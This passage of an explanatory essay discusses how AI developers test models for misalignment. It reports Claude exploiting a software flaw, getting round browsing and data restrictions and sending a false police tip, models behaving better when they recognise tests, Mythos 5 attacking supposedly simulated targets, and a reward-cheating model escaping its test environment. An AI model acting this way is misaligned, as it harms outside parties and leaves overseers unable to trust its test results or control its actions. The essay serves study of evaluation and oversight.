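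In response, Anthropic paused hacking tests of unreleased models by outside testers until it had new rules for the testers. It now asks them to run the tests without internet access by default, confirm that each exercise is solvable, tell the model what is off limits and watch each run as it happens (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). The company acknowledges that its earlier monitoring work had overlooked evaluations, particularly those run by outsiders.

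Less dramatic tests can also affect outsiders. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes how Claude used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, and worked around restrictions on data and on its own browsing tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the effects minimal. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that in one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

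*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations. This protects outsiders but makes the tests less like real use. Testers can build copies of websites, but a copy may lack the obstacles that led the agent to misbehave on the real site, and the agent may recognize it as a copy.

### Does the model recognise the test?

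A language model can sometimes detect from the prompt that it is being tested, unlike a credit model, which can't distinguish a test record from a real application (though the firm running it might). If the language model behaves better when it detects a test, the results will make it look safer than it is.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models a mixture of test material and records of real use and asked which was which. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the human comparison group scored 0.92. Because the models had been asked to look for tests, these scores don't show how often they would suspect one unprompted. In Anthropic's assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model remarked that it might be in a test in about 13% of the conversations generated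 by an automated auditor. This count leaves out any suspicion that the model didn't write down.

Both measurements are from 2025, and newer models may be better at recognising tests. One limitation listed in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is that this ability may be more common than the company believes.

Recognition can also make behaviour worse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated AISI's exercise in a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people. It also often attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. When Anthropic edited the record of an earlier incident to make it clearer that the setting was real, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still attacked.

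A developer can't dismiss a bad test result on the grounds that the model treated the people involved as fictional, because it could make the same mistake with real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers count bad behaviour in these cases as important evidence of a fault.

Good results are harder to interpret. Anthropic and AISI both found that newer models misbehaved much less than Mythos 5 in this kind of exercise. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic suggests better training may have contributed, while AISI can't rule out that the models were careful because they recognised a test. Testers can reduce this doubt by using realistic material, such as past conversations with users, and by suppressing the internal patterns linked to recognising tests. They can also compare test results with what monitoring finds after deployment, when users' requests are real.

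### How much can a good result rule out?

A good test result is reassuring only if a dangerous model would probably have failed. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model is dangerous, and that safe models always pass its test. A pass lowers that chance to about 1% if the test catches 90% of dangerous models, but only to about 8% if it catches 20%.

Researchers can estimate how much a test catches by running it on a model with a known fault. Anthropic trained a model on 80 flawed exercises in which it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations based partly on the summer's incidents, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked simulated systems. The company's released models did not misbehave to the same degree. So the simulations can detect a severe fault of this kind, but a model that is more cautious or has a milder fault might still pass.

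In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against the company's intentions. Anthropic argued, among other things, that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that tests would probably have revealed a severe fault, and that monitoring would probably limit the harm. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training.

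The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If the reassurance comes mainly from the models' limited ability, it will weaken as they improve, even if every test result stays the same.

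Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or remove any part of the text, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training made the model safer or just taught it to do well on those tests. An examiner can eventually check a credit model by comparing predicted defaults with actual ones, but an AI risk report has to be checked before a catastrophe happens.

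More access can help outsiders judge such a report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) drew on extensive private data about a different danger, that AI could greatly speed up AI research. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low for the models Anthropic had in mid-July, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.
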